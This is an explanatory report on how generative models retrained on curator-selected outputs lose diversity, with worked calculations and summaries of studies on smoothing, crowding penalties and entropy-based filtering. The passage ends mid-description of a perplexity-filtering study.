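# Keeping diversity when generative models are retrained on selected outputs: smoothed selection, entropy-aware filtering and negotiated curation

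## How repeated selection by one reward narrows a model

A generative model learns a probability distribution over outputs, such as images or texts, and samples from it to make new ones. Developers increasingly train these models on the outputs of earlier models, often after someone has selected the ones they liked. In a curated retraining loop, a model generates outputs, a curator selects some of them, the next model trains on the selection, and the cycle repeats. The curator may be one person, a group, or a reward model, which is a program trained to score outputs as human raters would.

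Parts of such loops already exist. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, a service that turns text prompts into images. It offers four images for each prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged ones. Bertrand's slides on the same research, *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data*, add LAION-Aesthetics, a subset that a reward model selected from a very large collection of web images. Bertrand points out that JourneyDB holds only the chosen images, so it lacks the three rejected ones and any record of the comparison. Training on such data nevertheless has the same effect as deliberately optimising the curator's preferences, and this effect becomes extreme over many rounds.

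### One round of the loop

Ferbach and colleagues describe a round in three steps.

1. **Generate.** The current model, with distribution p_t after t rounds, produces K candidates independently of one another. K is the pool size. For Midjourney it is four.
2. **Select.** The curator assigns each candidate a reward r, a number that is higher for preferred outputs, and picks one candidate. The pick is noisy: each candidate wins with probability proportional to e^r, the exponential of its reward. This is Bradley–Terry selection, after the two statisticians who proposed the rule for pairs in 1952.
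3. **Retrain.** After many such picks, the developer trains the next model on the winners by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model until the winners are as probable under it as possible.

When two candidates have similar rewards, Bradley–Terry selection favors the better one only slightly. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, the better one wins about 52.5% of the time. A single reward function represents one value set, the preferences of one group of curators. The basic theory uses the same value set for every pick in every round.

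Maximum likelihood training, if it works perfectly, reproduces the distribution of its training data. So the next model's distribution is simply the distribution of the winners, and the effect of a round comes down to one multiplication:

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · H(x)

H(x) is the selection weight of output x, the factor by which one round changes its probability. It is the average, over random draws of the K − 1 rivals, of

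K · e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over the rivals).

An output gains probability if its weight is above 1 and loses it if its weight is below 1. The weight is the pool size K times a fraction that can never exceed 1, so it can never exceed K, and small pools therefore limit how fast the model narrows. With pairwise choice, for example, K is 2, so no output can more than double its probability in one round, however good it is.

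As the pool grows, the formula simplifies. Divide the top and bottom by K: the output's own term in the denominator shrinks to nothing, and the rivals' terms settle, by the law of large numbers, on the average of e^r under the current model. Call that average Z_t. In the limit,

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / Z_t.

Each round multiplies the probability of an output x by e^(r(x)), then rescales all probabilities by the same factor so that they add up to 1. Over t rounds, the factors of e^(r(x)) multiply to e^(t·r(x)), and the rescaling doesn't change the ratios between probabilities. So p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p_0 is the model before the first round.

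### Fifty rounds with two outputs

Suppose a model can produce only two outputs, with rewards 1 and 0.9, and starts out equally likely to produce either. After t rounds, the first is e^(0.1·t) times as likely as the second. The values in the table are calculated from the large-pool formula, not measured in an experiment. The table includes entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is 1 bit when the two outputs are equally likely and zero when one has all the probability.

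| Rounds | First output relative to second | Probability of second | Average reward | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.950 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 26.9% | 0.973 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 11.9% | 0.988 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 148 | 0.7% | 0.999 | 0.06 |

After 50 rounds, the first output is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the second, even though the curator barely preferred it. The average reward has risen by about 0.05, but nearly all the variety has gone. This concentration of a model's probability on a small set of outputs over repeated rounds is called collapse.

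Smaller pools give the same outcome more slowly. With K = 2, the exact formula for the same two outputs gives a ratio between 12 and 13 after 50 rounds, instead of 148. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove a general guarantee of this kind for rewards between −1 and 1. For a reward gap of 0.1 and ordinary Bradley–Terry selection, their bound implies that the weaker output loses at least 1.1% relative to the stronger one in each round with pairs, at least 2.7% with pools of four, and 9.5% in the large-pool limit. The bound is loose for pairs (the true loss in the example is about 5% a round), but it is above zero for every pool size of two or more.

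### Why the loop stops only when the rewards are equal

The large-pool formula has a familiar look to anyone who has worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for fitting a model to human preferences. In RLHF the developer looks for the distribution that maximises

average reward − β · (KL divergence from the starting model).

A developer can train a model to maximise expected reward r minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from its starting distribution p_0. The exact solution is p_0 · e^(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. Setting β to 1/t gives p_0 · e^(t·r), again rescaled, which is the distribution the retraining loop reaches after t rounds. Ferbach and colleagues call this connection surprising, since nobody in the loop maximises a reward or computes a penalty.

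An RLHF developer can choose a large β to keep the model close to where it started. In the retraining loop, the penalty's weight is instead 1/t after t rounds, so it falls from 1 after the first round to 0.1 after ten and 0.02 after fifty. No one has to decide to weaken the penalty, because it weakens as people keep picking outputs they like and developers keep training on those picks.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove how fast the reward climbs. Their result concerns the average of e^r, not of r itself, and in the large-pool limit it takes one line. The new average of e^r equals the old average of e^(2r) divided by the old average of e^r, which is the same as

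old average + (variance of e^r) / (old average).

The gain in a round is proportional to how much the rewards vary across the model's current outputs. For a finite pool, the gain is provably at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest value that e^r can take. For the plain reward r, the large-pool formula implies that the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance. In the two-output example, the variance starts at 0.0025, and the first round raises the average reward by the same amount, from 0.9500 to 0.9525.

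The spread of rewards therefore drives the improvement, which in turn removes the spread. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the rewards have an upper limit, the average of e^r converges to its maximum and the variance goes to zero. The loop stops changing the model only when the variance is zero, meaning that every output the model can still produce has the same reward. Wei and colleagues prove the same condition for a finite set of outputs.

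The reward level at which the loop settles may be low, because selection can only reweight what the model already produces. A model whose outputs are all equally mediocre stays as it is. The loop can also settle on more than one output. If the starting model gives positive probability to the outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. They keep their original proportions to each other, while the probability of all other outputs falls to zero. How narrow the final model is therefore depends on how many outputs tie for the highest reward, which may be very few if the reward is finely graded.

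### The experiments

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial datasets and one set of small photographs.

The first artificial dataset consists of points in the plane around eight centres. The reward is highest everywhere within distance 1 of one chosen centre and falls steeply outside. The experimenters ran five rounds with a small diffusion model, which turns noise into data step by step. In each round they generated 10,000 points, kept 5,000 by pairwise choice and trained a new model from scratch. When they trained only on selected points, seven of the eight clusters disappeared. In the second dataset, the points form two interlocking crescents, and the reward is a classifier's probability for one of them. After the same procedure, only that crescent was left.

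The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The starting model had trained on the collection's 50,000 training images. Each round produced 50,000 new images, of which Bradley–Terry selection kept 2,500. The pools therefore probably held about 20 images each, if they did not overlap. The rewards came from a separate image classifier with 92.39% accuracy.

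In one run the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image shows an airplane. Over ten rounds the airplane class took over and the average reward rose steadily. This confirms that the mechanism works in a real image model, though the outcome was almost guaranteed because the reward directly favoured airplanes. The selection was also strong. In the large-pool formula, one round favours an image with airplane probability 1 over an image with probability 0 by a factor of e^5, as much as fifty rounds did in the two-output example.

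The other reward was fifteen times the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. It did not depend on which class that was, so a clear frog could score as well as a clear ship. Yet the class proportions became increasingly uneven over 20 rounds, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves. A reward that seems to be only about quality can therefore change what the model depicts.

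Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, went up in these runs. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, got much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the unequal classes and less to poor images. A developer who checked only whether individual images looked good would have thought the model was improving.

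These experiments are small. The photographs are tiny, most figures show a single run, and the longest loop had 20 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues also continued training the previous image model each round, because retraining from scratch took 20 hours on a high-end processor. At least one later paper repeated the result. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a CIFAR-10 model under honest curation again drifted towards airplanes, the class its simulated users preferred.

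### What the proof takes for granted

The collapse result is a theorem, but about an idealised loop.

Under exact retraining, the next model reproduces the distribution of the winners perfectly. This requires a model that can represent any distribution, unlimited data and flawless training. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and labels it an idealisation. Real training adds errors, which can narrow a model on their own. Bertrand gives a simple example without a curator. If you fit a bell curve to a finite sample, draw a new sample from the fitted curve and keep repeating the process, the expected width shrinks towards zero. Selection causes collapse even without such errors, and a real loop would have both selection and errors.

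The e^(t·r) formula holds in the limit of large pools. For a finite pool size K, Falahati and colleagues bound the error within the regions of near-maximal reward at a multiple of √(log K / K). For a pool of four, as in Midjourney, that square root is about 0.6, so the formula is a poor guide to the speed of convergence. The convergence theorem does not require large pools.

The reward is fixed, so curators are assumed to have the same preferences in every round, although Wei and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to a model's outputs changes what people write and think.

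Every training example comes from the retraining loop, with no outside data. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed in reference data, such as human-made images, it kept the classes in roughly even proportions.

The result also assumes one reward for everybody, which is the assumption most obviously false of a real public. It therefore identifies a steady pressure towards collapse, which something else in the loop has to offset, but does not imply that every model trained on selected synthetic data will collapse.

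### Three remedies and two questions

Researchers have proposed several ways to offset this narrowing by changing how outputs are selected. Smoothed selection averages each output's weight with those of similar outputs, or weakens the selection overall, so that no small group of outputs gains share as quickly. Entropy-aware filtering keeps or favours varied or surprising training samples, using this criterion alongside reward or in place of it. In negotiated curation, several curators agree on the selection rule, for instance by setting the share of selections that each curator's reward will decide.

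Whether any of these methods works depends on the aim. One aim is diversity, which means keeping the outputs varied, as measured by entropy. The other is coverage, which means that outputs each group of curators values keep a positive probability in the long run. With several value sets, a model can achieve one aim without the other. People who write about collapse often treat the two as one problem, which does little harm when there is only a single value set.

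Suppose a model writes poems for two groups of readers, one that wants rhyme and one that wants free verse. After many rounds of selection, it might produce a thousand different rhymed poems, all equally often, and no free verse. Its entropy would be high, at about 10 bits, but the second group would get nothing it wants. If the model instead produced just two poems, one of each kind, equally often, its entropy would be only 1 bit, but both groups would still get something they value. A remedy that raises entropy could therefore move a model towards the first state, and one that guarantees each group a share could leave it in the second.

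In the eight-cluster experiment, Ferbach and colleagues deliberately made the reward flat near the chosen centre so that the model would not shrink to a single point. The theory predicts that a disc of varied points would remain in the long run, but nothing would be left for anyone who valued one of the other seven clusters. The same risk arises when the curators are all alike. The documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, whose ratings were used to train the LAION-Aesthetics reward model, warns that the raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Ferbach and colleagues think a similar bias is likely in JourneyDB. Increasing variety among the images that such raters like would not preserve the images that only other people like.

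## Smoothing the selection weights

"Smoothing" can mean four things in a curated retraining loop, with different long-run results. A developer can raise the temperature, a number that divides the reward before selection, to make the picks more random. The other three methods use a smoothing kernel, a function that averages over neighbouring outputs and usually gives the nearest ones the most weight. The developer can use it to average the selection weights of similar outputs, to scatter the selected outputs a little before retraining on them, or to measure how crowded each region of outputs is and penalise the crowded ones.

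A limited search found no published test of any of these kernels inside a curated retraining loop. Differential Smoothing, a method with a similar name, alters rewards in reinforcement learning. The evidence consists of calculations and of theorems about related systems, some from evolutionary theory. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this report from the large-pool formula.

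### Raising the temperature

In Falahati and colleagues' selection rule, the probability of selecting each candidate is proportional to e^(r/T), where T is the temperature. The large-pool formula still holds with r/T in place of r, so after t rounds p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)/T).

Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 makes collapse take five times as long but leads to the same result. In the earlier example with rewards 1 and 0.9, the better output is 2.7 times as likely as the other after 50 rounds at temperature 5, compared with 148 times at temperature 1. At temperature 1 the ratio reaches 2.7 after 10 rounds, and at temperature 5 it reaches 148 after 250 rounds.

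The average reward also rises five times more slowly, so a fixed temperature doesn't change how much variety the model loses for a given gain in reward. The model after 50 rounds at temperature 5 is identical to the model after 10 rounds at temperature 1, so a developer could get the same mix of reward and variety by using temperature 1 and stopping early.

The effect of a temperature also depends on the scale of the reward. Ferbach and colleagues multiplied a classifier's probability by 5 to get their airplane reward, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to 0.2. Falahati and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 in an experiment with a small version of the language model GPT-2. Both settings sharpen selection, whereas a remedy for lost diversity would soften it.

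Pool size works much like temperature when rewards are close together. To a first approximation, the selection weight of an output is then

H(x) ≈ 1 + ((K − 1)/K) · (r(x) − average reward).

A pool of K therefore acts like a very large pool at temperature K/(K − 1). This temperature is 2 for pairs, 1.33 for pools of four and 1.01 for pools of a hundred. For a pool of one it is infinite, since there is nothing to choose between. Pairs are the smallest pools that allow any selection, and they only halve the speed of collapse. Small pools slow collapse more when rewards are far apart, because no weight can exceed K. Falahati and colleagues found that smaller pools lost diversity more slowly in a toy model, as expected.

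### Raising the temperature every round

Suppose the developer uses a different temperature T_s in each round s. The exponents add up, and

p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x) · S_t), where S_t = 1/T_1 + 1/T_2 + … + 1/T_t.

S_t is the number of ordinary rounds of selection the loop has been through. The model still collapses if S_t grows without limit, but it keeps every output it started with if S_t approaches a finite value.

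If the temperature equals the number of the round (1, 2, 3 and so on), the sum grows like the logarithm of t, which has no upper limit, so the loop collapses in theory. In practice, the weaker of the two outputs still has 39% after 50 rounds, and the ratio reaches 148 only after about 3 × 10^21 rounds, far more than anyone will run. The schedule can therefore be adequate for close rewards even though it fails in the limit. It does little for outputs that score much lower. With a reward gap of 5, it makes the better output more than two million times as likely as the other within ten rounds.

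If the temperature equals the square of the round number (1, 4, 9 and so on), the sum of the inverse temperatures approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, and the weaker output never falls below 46%. But the curator's selection over infinitely many rounds then amounts to only 1.64 ordinary rounds, 1 of which is the first round, so diversity survives because selection in effect stops. The final model is the one that RLHF would produce with a fixed penalty weight of about 0.6.

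Neither schedule helps a group whose favourite outputs score low under the single reward. Temperature shrinks all reward gaps in the same proportion, so outputs still disappear in the same order.

### Averaging the weights of similar outputs

Retraining still reduces variety when each output is given the average selection weight of its neighbourhood, even though this keeps any single output from getting much more weight than similar ones. In the large-pool limit, this smoothing replaces e^r(x) with its kernel average, A(x). Each round, the loop then multiplies p_t(x) by A(x) and rescales, which is equivalent to ordinary selection with reward log A(x). The collapse theorem therefore applies unchanged, and the model narrows to the outputs with the highest smoothed reward.

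What changes is which outputs win. Imagine outputs arranged along a line, most of them with reward 0. A narrow region of width 0.2 has reward 2, and a broad region of width 2, some distance away, has reward 1.5. Under ordinary selection the narrow region wins. Now average e^r over a window of width 1:

- At the centre of the narrow region, a fifth of the window has e^2 = 7.39 and the rest has 1, so the average is 2.28.
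- In the middle of the broad region the whole window has e^1.5 = 4.48.

The broad region now grows by a factor of almost 2 relative to the narrow one in every round. That may be desirable if the narrow peak is an error in the reward model, since a real improvement would probably extend to similar outputs. But if the peak is the favourite of a small group, the developer has removed it.

Averaging can even reduce diversity. In the eight-cluster experiment, ordinary selection should leave a disc of equally good points around the chosen centre. Averaging e^r with a bell-shaped kernel breaks this tie. Points near the edge have more low-reward neighbours than points near the centre, so their smoothed reward is lower and the disc shrinks towards its central point. Where the reward already has a single rounded peak, averaging mostly slows the loss of diversity. For r = −x²/2 and a bell-shaped kernel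 with standard deviation s, the smoothed reward is −x²/(2(1 + s²)) plus a constant, so the kernel has the same effect as a temperature of 1 + s².

The closest proved result concerns averages over raters instead of neighbouring outputs. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random noise to each candidate's reward to represent differences between raters and inconsistency within a single rater. They define Q(x) as the average of e^(reward) for output x over this noise and prove that the loop collapses onto the outputs with the highest Q. Their proof allows the noise distribution to differ between outputs when the pools are infinitely large. For finite pools, it requires the same distribution for every output, in which case the noise doesn't change which outputs the loop collapses onto.

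Averaging exponentials of reward can favor an output that divides raters over one that they all like. Suppose half the raters give one output a reward of 2 and the other half give it 0, while everybody gives a second output 1.4. The second has the higher average reward, 1.4 against 1. But Q, the average of the exponentials, is 4.19 for the divisive output and 4.06 for the other, so the divisive output eventually takes over in a large-pool loop. Falahati and colleagues object that the model of Zhao and colleagues treats disagreement as noise around one shared preference, which doesn't describe groups that want different things.

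Zhao and colleagues also show that the loop's end state is unstable without reference data, in that a bounded change in the reward can move it a long way. If two outputs start out equally likely and have the same reward, raising one reward by 0.001 makes that output e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other after 10,000 rounds. Averaging over neighbours introduces many such small changes, and which outputs benefit depends on what lies near them.

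### Scattering the selected outputs

A developer can apply a kernel to the outputs themselves. After selection, the developer perturbs each chosen output slightly, for instance by adding noise to an image or rewording a text, and trains the next model on the perturbed versions. The perturbations widen the distribution, which can balance the narrowing caused by selection.

In a simple example, each output is a number x with reward r = −x²/2, which peaks at x = 0 and falls off on both sides. The current model's outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance v.

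1. Selection multiplies the density by e^(−x²/2), which reduces the variance from v to v/(1 + v).
2. Scattering with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the variance.
3. The two cancel when v − v/(1 + v) = 0.01, which gives v = 0.105.

The next table compares this loop with ordinary selection, selection at a temperature of 5, and selection with weights averaged by a kernel of the same width. Each starts with a variance of 1.

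| Rounds | Ordinary selection | Temperature 5 | Averaged weights | Scattered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.105 |

Only scattering stops the narrowing, but it permanently lowers the average reward because some of the perturbed outputs are always worse than their originals. The average reward settles at about −0.053, below the maximum of 0. A wider kernel keeps more variety but lowers the reward further. With a kernel standard deviation of 0.2, the variance settles at 0.221.

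Evolutionary theorists have studied this balance for a long time. In their terms the reward is fitness, selection is replication, and scattering is mutation. Alfaro and Carles (2016), in *Replicator-mutator equations with quadratic fitness*, analyse a continuous-time version that Tsimring and colleagues introduced as a model of RNA virus populations:

∂u/∂t = σ² · ∂²u/∂x² + (f(x) − average fitness) · u.

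Here u is the density of the population at trait value x, f is fitness, and σ sets the strength of mutation. The first term on the right spreads the population out. The second raises the density of traits with above-average fitness and lowers the density of the others. For f(x) = −x², Alfaro and Carles solve the equation exactly and prove that every starting distribution converges to the same bell curve, centred on 0 with variance σ. Converting the retraining example to their units gives a variance of 0.100, compared with 0.105 for the loop with separate rounds.

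Because the limit doesn't depend on the starting distribution, any variety the original model had beyond this width is lost. Suppose a second group's favourite output is at x = 2. In the settled model, outputs near 2 are about five billionths as likely as outputs near 0. A bell-shaped kernel gives every output a positive probability, so the model still meets the definition of coverage, but the second group would almost never see anything it likes.

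Real outputs vary in many ways at once. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) gives explicit solutions for bell-shaped populations with several traits. In the retraining example, the variance of an extra dimension that doesn't affect the reward grows by 0.01 every round without limit, while a dimension in which the reward falls off steeply stays narrow. Scattering therefore adds variety mainly in features the curator doesn't care about. A group that disagrees with the curator is likely to want variety in other features.

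If the reward has several peaks, the outcome depends on their shape as well as their height. *Evolutionary branching via replicator-mutator equations* (2018) shows that the long-run population follows the equation's "ground state", which the fitness function and mutation rate determine together, and works out when a population splits into separate branches. The population can split, but distant peaks that differ even slightly will generally end up with very unequal shares. As with averaged weights, a broad peak can beat a higher but narrower one. For example, suppose a steep peak has reward 1 − 50x² and a distant, gentler one has reward 0.9 − x²/2, where x is the distance from each peak's centre. With a scatter of 0.1, many perturbed copies from the steep peak are poor outputs. Once the population around each peak has settled to a stable width, the gentle peak gains 39% on the steep one per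 round.

Unlike the other kinds of smoothing, scattering creates outputs that the model did not produce before, so the reward can rise past that of the best original output. Alfaro and Carles recall an earlier result that, when fitness rises steadily with x, a population with thin enough tails flattens out while its centre moves away at increasing speed. If a reward model always favoured longer answers, a loop with scattering could similarly drift towards ever longer ones. Its outputs would be varied, but all far from anything that people had written.

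For scattering to protect distant outputs, some of the perturbations have to be large. Mixing in reference data is an extreme version of this, since a fixed fraction of the next training set comes from a reference distribution regardless of what won. Zhao and colleagues write the update as

p_(t+1)(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_t(x) · H(x),

where α is the fraction of reference data and p_ref its distribution. Every output keeps a probability of at least α · p_ref(x). In the two-output example, with 10% reference data split equally between the outputs, the weaker one settles at 31%.

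For infinitely large pools, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence with any positive share α of reference data, provided that those data include the best outputs and some technical conditions hold. For finite pools of K outputs, their proof requires α to exceed (K − 1)/K, which is half for pairs and three quarters for pools of four. They leave open whether the loop converges with less reference data. Unlike scattering the winners, this remedy needs outside data.

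### Penalising crowded regions

In genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by selecting and varying a population of candidates, the population can also converge on one optimum. Goldberg and Richardson proposed a remedy in 1987 that became known as fitness sharing. It divides each candidate's fitness by the number of similar candidates in the population, which lowers the fitness of candidates in crowded regions. A kernel determines how similar two candidates must be to count toward that number.

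Carried over to the retraining loop, the rule would divide the selection weight by the crowding around an output:

p_(t+1)(x) is proportional to p_t(x) · e^(r(x)) / C_t(x),

where C_t(x) is the share of the model's current probability that lies near x. Suppose the good outputs form two separate clusters, each small enough for the kernel to cover and with roughly constant reward. If a cluster holds a share m of the probability, the crowding in it is also m. The update multiplies m by e^r/m, and m cancels. After a single round, the clusters have shares proportional to e^r, whatever they had before, and they keep those shares.

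For clusters with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the shares are 52.5% and 47.5%. A gentler penalty, dividing by the square root of the crowding, also keeps both clusters but splits them less evenly, with shares proportional to e^(2r), or 55% and 45%. Penalizing crowding is the only one of the four kinds of smoothing that keeps substantial shares at separate optima of unequal height without using outside data or ending selection.

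The result depends on choosing the right kernel width. If the kernel is so wide that it covers both clusters, every output has the same crowding, the penalty has no effect, and the better cluster takes over as before. If it is so narrow that it covers only the output itself, every output ends up with probability proportional to e^r, and poor outputs survive because there are so many of them. For example, if one of 1,000 outputs has reward 3 and the rest have reward 0, the good one gets just 2% of the probability.

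A kernel of the right width does not preserve variety within a cluster. Outputs in the same cluster are about equally crowded, so the penalty barely affects selection among them, and the cluster narrows to its best member. To keep both the clusters and some variety within each, a developer would have to combine the crowding penalty with scattering.

Choosing the width requires a similarity measure that places outputs far apart when different groups value them. In the earlier poetry example, a measure based on subject matter would place a rhymed and an unrhymed poem about the sea close together. The kernel would then spread probability across subjects without protecting the free verse.

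Even with a suitable measure, fitness sharing sets the shares according to the size of the rewards. If the reward model gives rhymed poems 1 and free verse 0, the result is 73% rhymed poems and 27% free verse. This split stays the same whether a tenth or half of the public reads free verse, and regardless of any agreement between the two groups of readers. A developer could make the split equal by adding 1 to the reward of every free-verse poem, but somebody would first have to decide that it should be equal.

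## Filtering for entropy and rewarding it

An entropy bonus adds more to an output's score the less likely the model is to produce it. Computing the bonus requires only the model's probability for each output, not the measure of similarity that a crowding penalty needs. Developers can also filter for entropy by retraining only on the outputs that are most varied, or that the model predicts worst.

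### An entropy bonus in the ideal loop

Suppose the curator selects by the score

r(x) − λ · log p_t(x)

instead of r(x) alone, where λ sets the strength of the bonus. The logarithm of a small probability is strongly negative, so subtracting it helps rare outputs most. The results that follow are calculations from the large-pool formula, not published theorems or measurements. One round now gives

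p_(t+1)(x) is proportional to p_t(x)^(1−λ) · e^(r(x)).

The model stops changing when every output has the same score. Setting r(x) − λ · log p(x) equal to a constant and solving for p gives the fixed point:

p(x) is proportional to e^(r(x)/λ).

With λ between 0 and 1, the loop converges to this point from any starting model that gives every output some probability. Each round closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in the log ratio of any two outputs' probabilities. Small pools have the same fixed point, because candidates with equal scores are equally likely to win.

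Take two equally large regions of outputs, with rewards 1 and 0.9, that start with half the probability each.

| Strength of bonus (λ) | Weaker region after 50 rounds | Weaker region in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 27.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

With λ = 0.1, the regions settle at 73:27, the split that ordinary selection reaches after 10 rounds from an even start. With λ = 0.02, they settle at more than 99:1, which ordinary selection reaches after 50 rounds. In general, the loop with the bonus settles at the split that ordinary selection would reach from an even start after 1/λ rounds. A weak bonus therefore prevents collapse onto a single point but can still leave the weaker region with almost nothing.

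The bonus also doesn't depend on who values which output. In the earlier poetry example, suppose the model can write 1,000 rhymed poems with reward 1 and 1,000 free-verse poems with reward 0. With λ = 0.1, only about one poem in 22,000 is free verse at the fixed point. Equal rewards don't guarantee equal shares either. If the model could write 1,000 rhymed poems and only 10 free-verse poems, all with reward 1, about 1% of its output would be free verse, because the bonus spreads probability evenly over outputs rather than over groups of readers.

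A stronger bonus would bring back the free verse, along with everything else that has a low reward. Suppose there are 1,000 good outputs with reward 1 and a million poor ones with reward 0. The poor outputs get 4% of the probability at λ = 0.1 and 87% at λ = 0.2. The usable range of λ can be narrow, and it depends on how many poor outputs are possible, which nobody knows in advance.

Six published studies test rules similar to this one. Two filter the training texts in a retraining loop that has no reward. The other four add entropy terms or variety filters to reinforcement learning, with a single reward per task. None of the six measures what several value sets keep, so they offer evidence about diversity but only indirect evidence about coverage.

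### Keeping the least repetitive texts

A filter can measure variety from the text alone. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, uses an estimator that Kontoyiannis and colleagues published in 1998. It estimates the entropy rate of a text, which is the average amount of new information per word, from how far the text repeats itself:

1. Starting at each word in turn, find the shortest run of words that does not occur earlier in the text.
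2. Add up the lengths of these runs over all n words.
3. Divide n · log₂ n by the total.

Take the eight-word text "the cat sat and the cat sat down".

| Starting word | the | cat | sat | and | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of shortest new run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At the second "the", the runs "the", "the cat" and "the cat sat" have all occurred earlier, but "the cat sat down" is new, so the length is 4. The lengths add up to 14, which gives 8 · 3 / 14 = 1.71 bits per word. The text "the cat sat and a dog lay down" has no repetition, so every length is 1 and the score is 3 bits. Scrambling those eight words would not change the score, because the estimator measures repetition and not whether the text makes sense.

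Kontoyiannis and colleagues proved that the score converges to the true entropy rate as the text grows, provided the source's statistics stay constant over time. The score is too high for short texts, because the early words have little before them to match. Mitchell therefore scores the first 1,500 words of each document. At that length, a score of 0.79 bits means that the shortest new run averages about 13 words, so the text repeats long phrases.

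The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters whose weights Meta has released. In each generation the model wrote 80 long documents: two on each of ten topics in four domains (encyclopedic, creative, scientific and conversational). Mitchell selected 40 of them, ten per domain, and continued training the same model on those. After six generations, with no human text added at any point, he compared three ways of selecting the 40:

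- at random;
- by the model's own uncertainty, taking the documents with the highest average entropy in the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word);
- by the match-length score.

| Documents at generation 6 | Random | Filter on model probabilities | Text-only filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-length score (bits per word) | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word sequences, compared with random | – | +7% | +42% |
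| Vocabulary, compared with random | – | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word sequences, compared with random | – | −3% | −19% |

All of the text-only filter's gains are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The filter based on model probabilities had a significant gain only in the match-length score, and its gains on the other three measures could easily be due to chance.

Even the better filter mostly delayed the loss. The 40 documents it would select from the starting pool average 3.98 bits per word, while the documents at generation 6 average 1.43. In a regression over all the generations, bits per word were higher overall with the text-only filter, but the rate of decline did not differ significantly (p = 0.067).

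Each condition also had only one chain of models. The significance tests compare the 80 documents at the end of each chain, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if the chains were trained again. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same order, with 2.91 bits for the text-only filter, 2.41 for the filter on model probabilities and 2.12 for random selection.

Mitchell also tested two simpler measures of repetition as alternatives to match lengths, running each through all six generations. Selecting the texts that gzip compresses least gave 17% more distinct three-word sequences than random selection. Selecting the texts with the fewest repeated four-word sequences gave no significant benefit, even in reducing repetition. He attributes the advantage of match lengths over simpler statistics to their sensitivity to repetition across long stretches of a document.

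The filter did not prevent a loss of accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the sensible ending to a passage. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to between 65.2% and 65.7% in all three conditions. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics did not decline significantly in any of them. The extra variety doesn't seem to be nonsense, though. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, rated the outputs without being told which condition each came from. It gave the text-only filter 2.35 out of 5 for coherence, against 2.20 for random selection, and 3.23 against 3.00 for following instructions. Only the difference in following instructions is significant, and coherence was poor in all conditions.

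### Why filtering by surprise gave different results

The filter on model probabilities failed because its scores became nearly identical. Their standard deviation fell from 2.17 in the first generation to 0.13 after one round of training. Ranking documents by such similar scores is close to drawing them at random.

The wide spread at the start was not much use either. Mitchell found that it mainly reflected the model's familiarity with each topic and had no significant correlation with the match-length score. Across all generations, the two filters' selections had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.35, meaning that 35% of the documents chosen by at least one filter were chosen by both. Two random selections of 10 documents out of 20 would score about 0.33, so the filters agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

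This result appears to contradict *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024), which found that filtering by the model's surprise works well. The paper measures surprise by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log q over a document's tokens, where q is the probability the model gives to each token. If every token had probability 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. In the paper's examples, a passage about the amendments to the United States constitution has a perplexity of 1.6 for Llama2-7B, while the abstract of a research paper has 44.5. Mitchell calls this surplexity filtering. His main experiment uses a closely related score, but he also computed surplexity itself and found that its spread shrank by a factor of 9 to 11 after one round.

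Gambetta and colleagues ran ten rounds of generation and training with each of four language models, repeating each setting three times. In every round, the model continued the same 1,000 prompts, and they added the results to a pool that began with 15,000 human-written documents. They used the current model to score the whole pool, then trained that model on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity.

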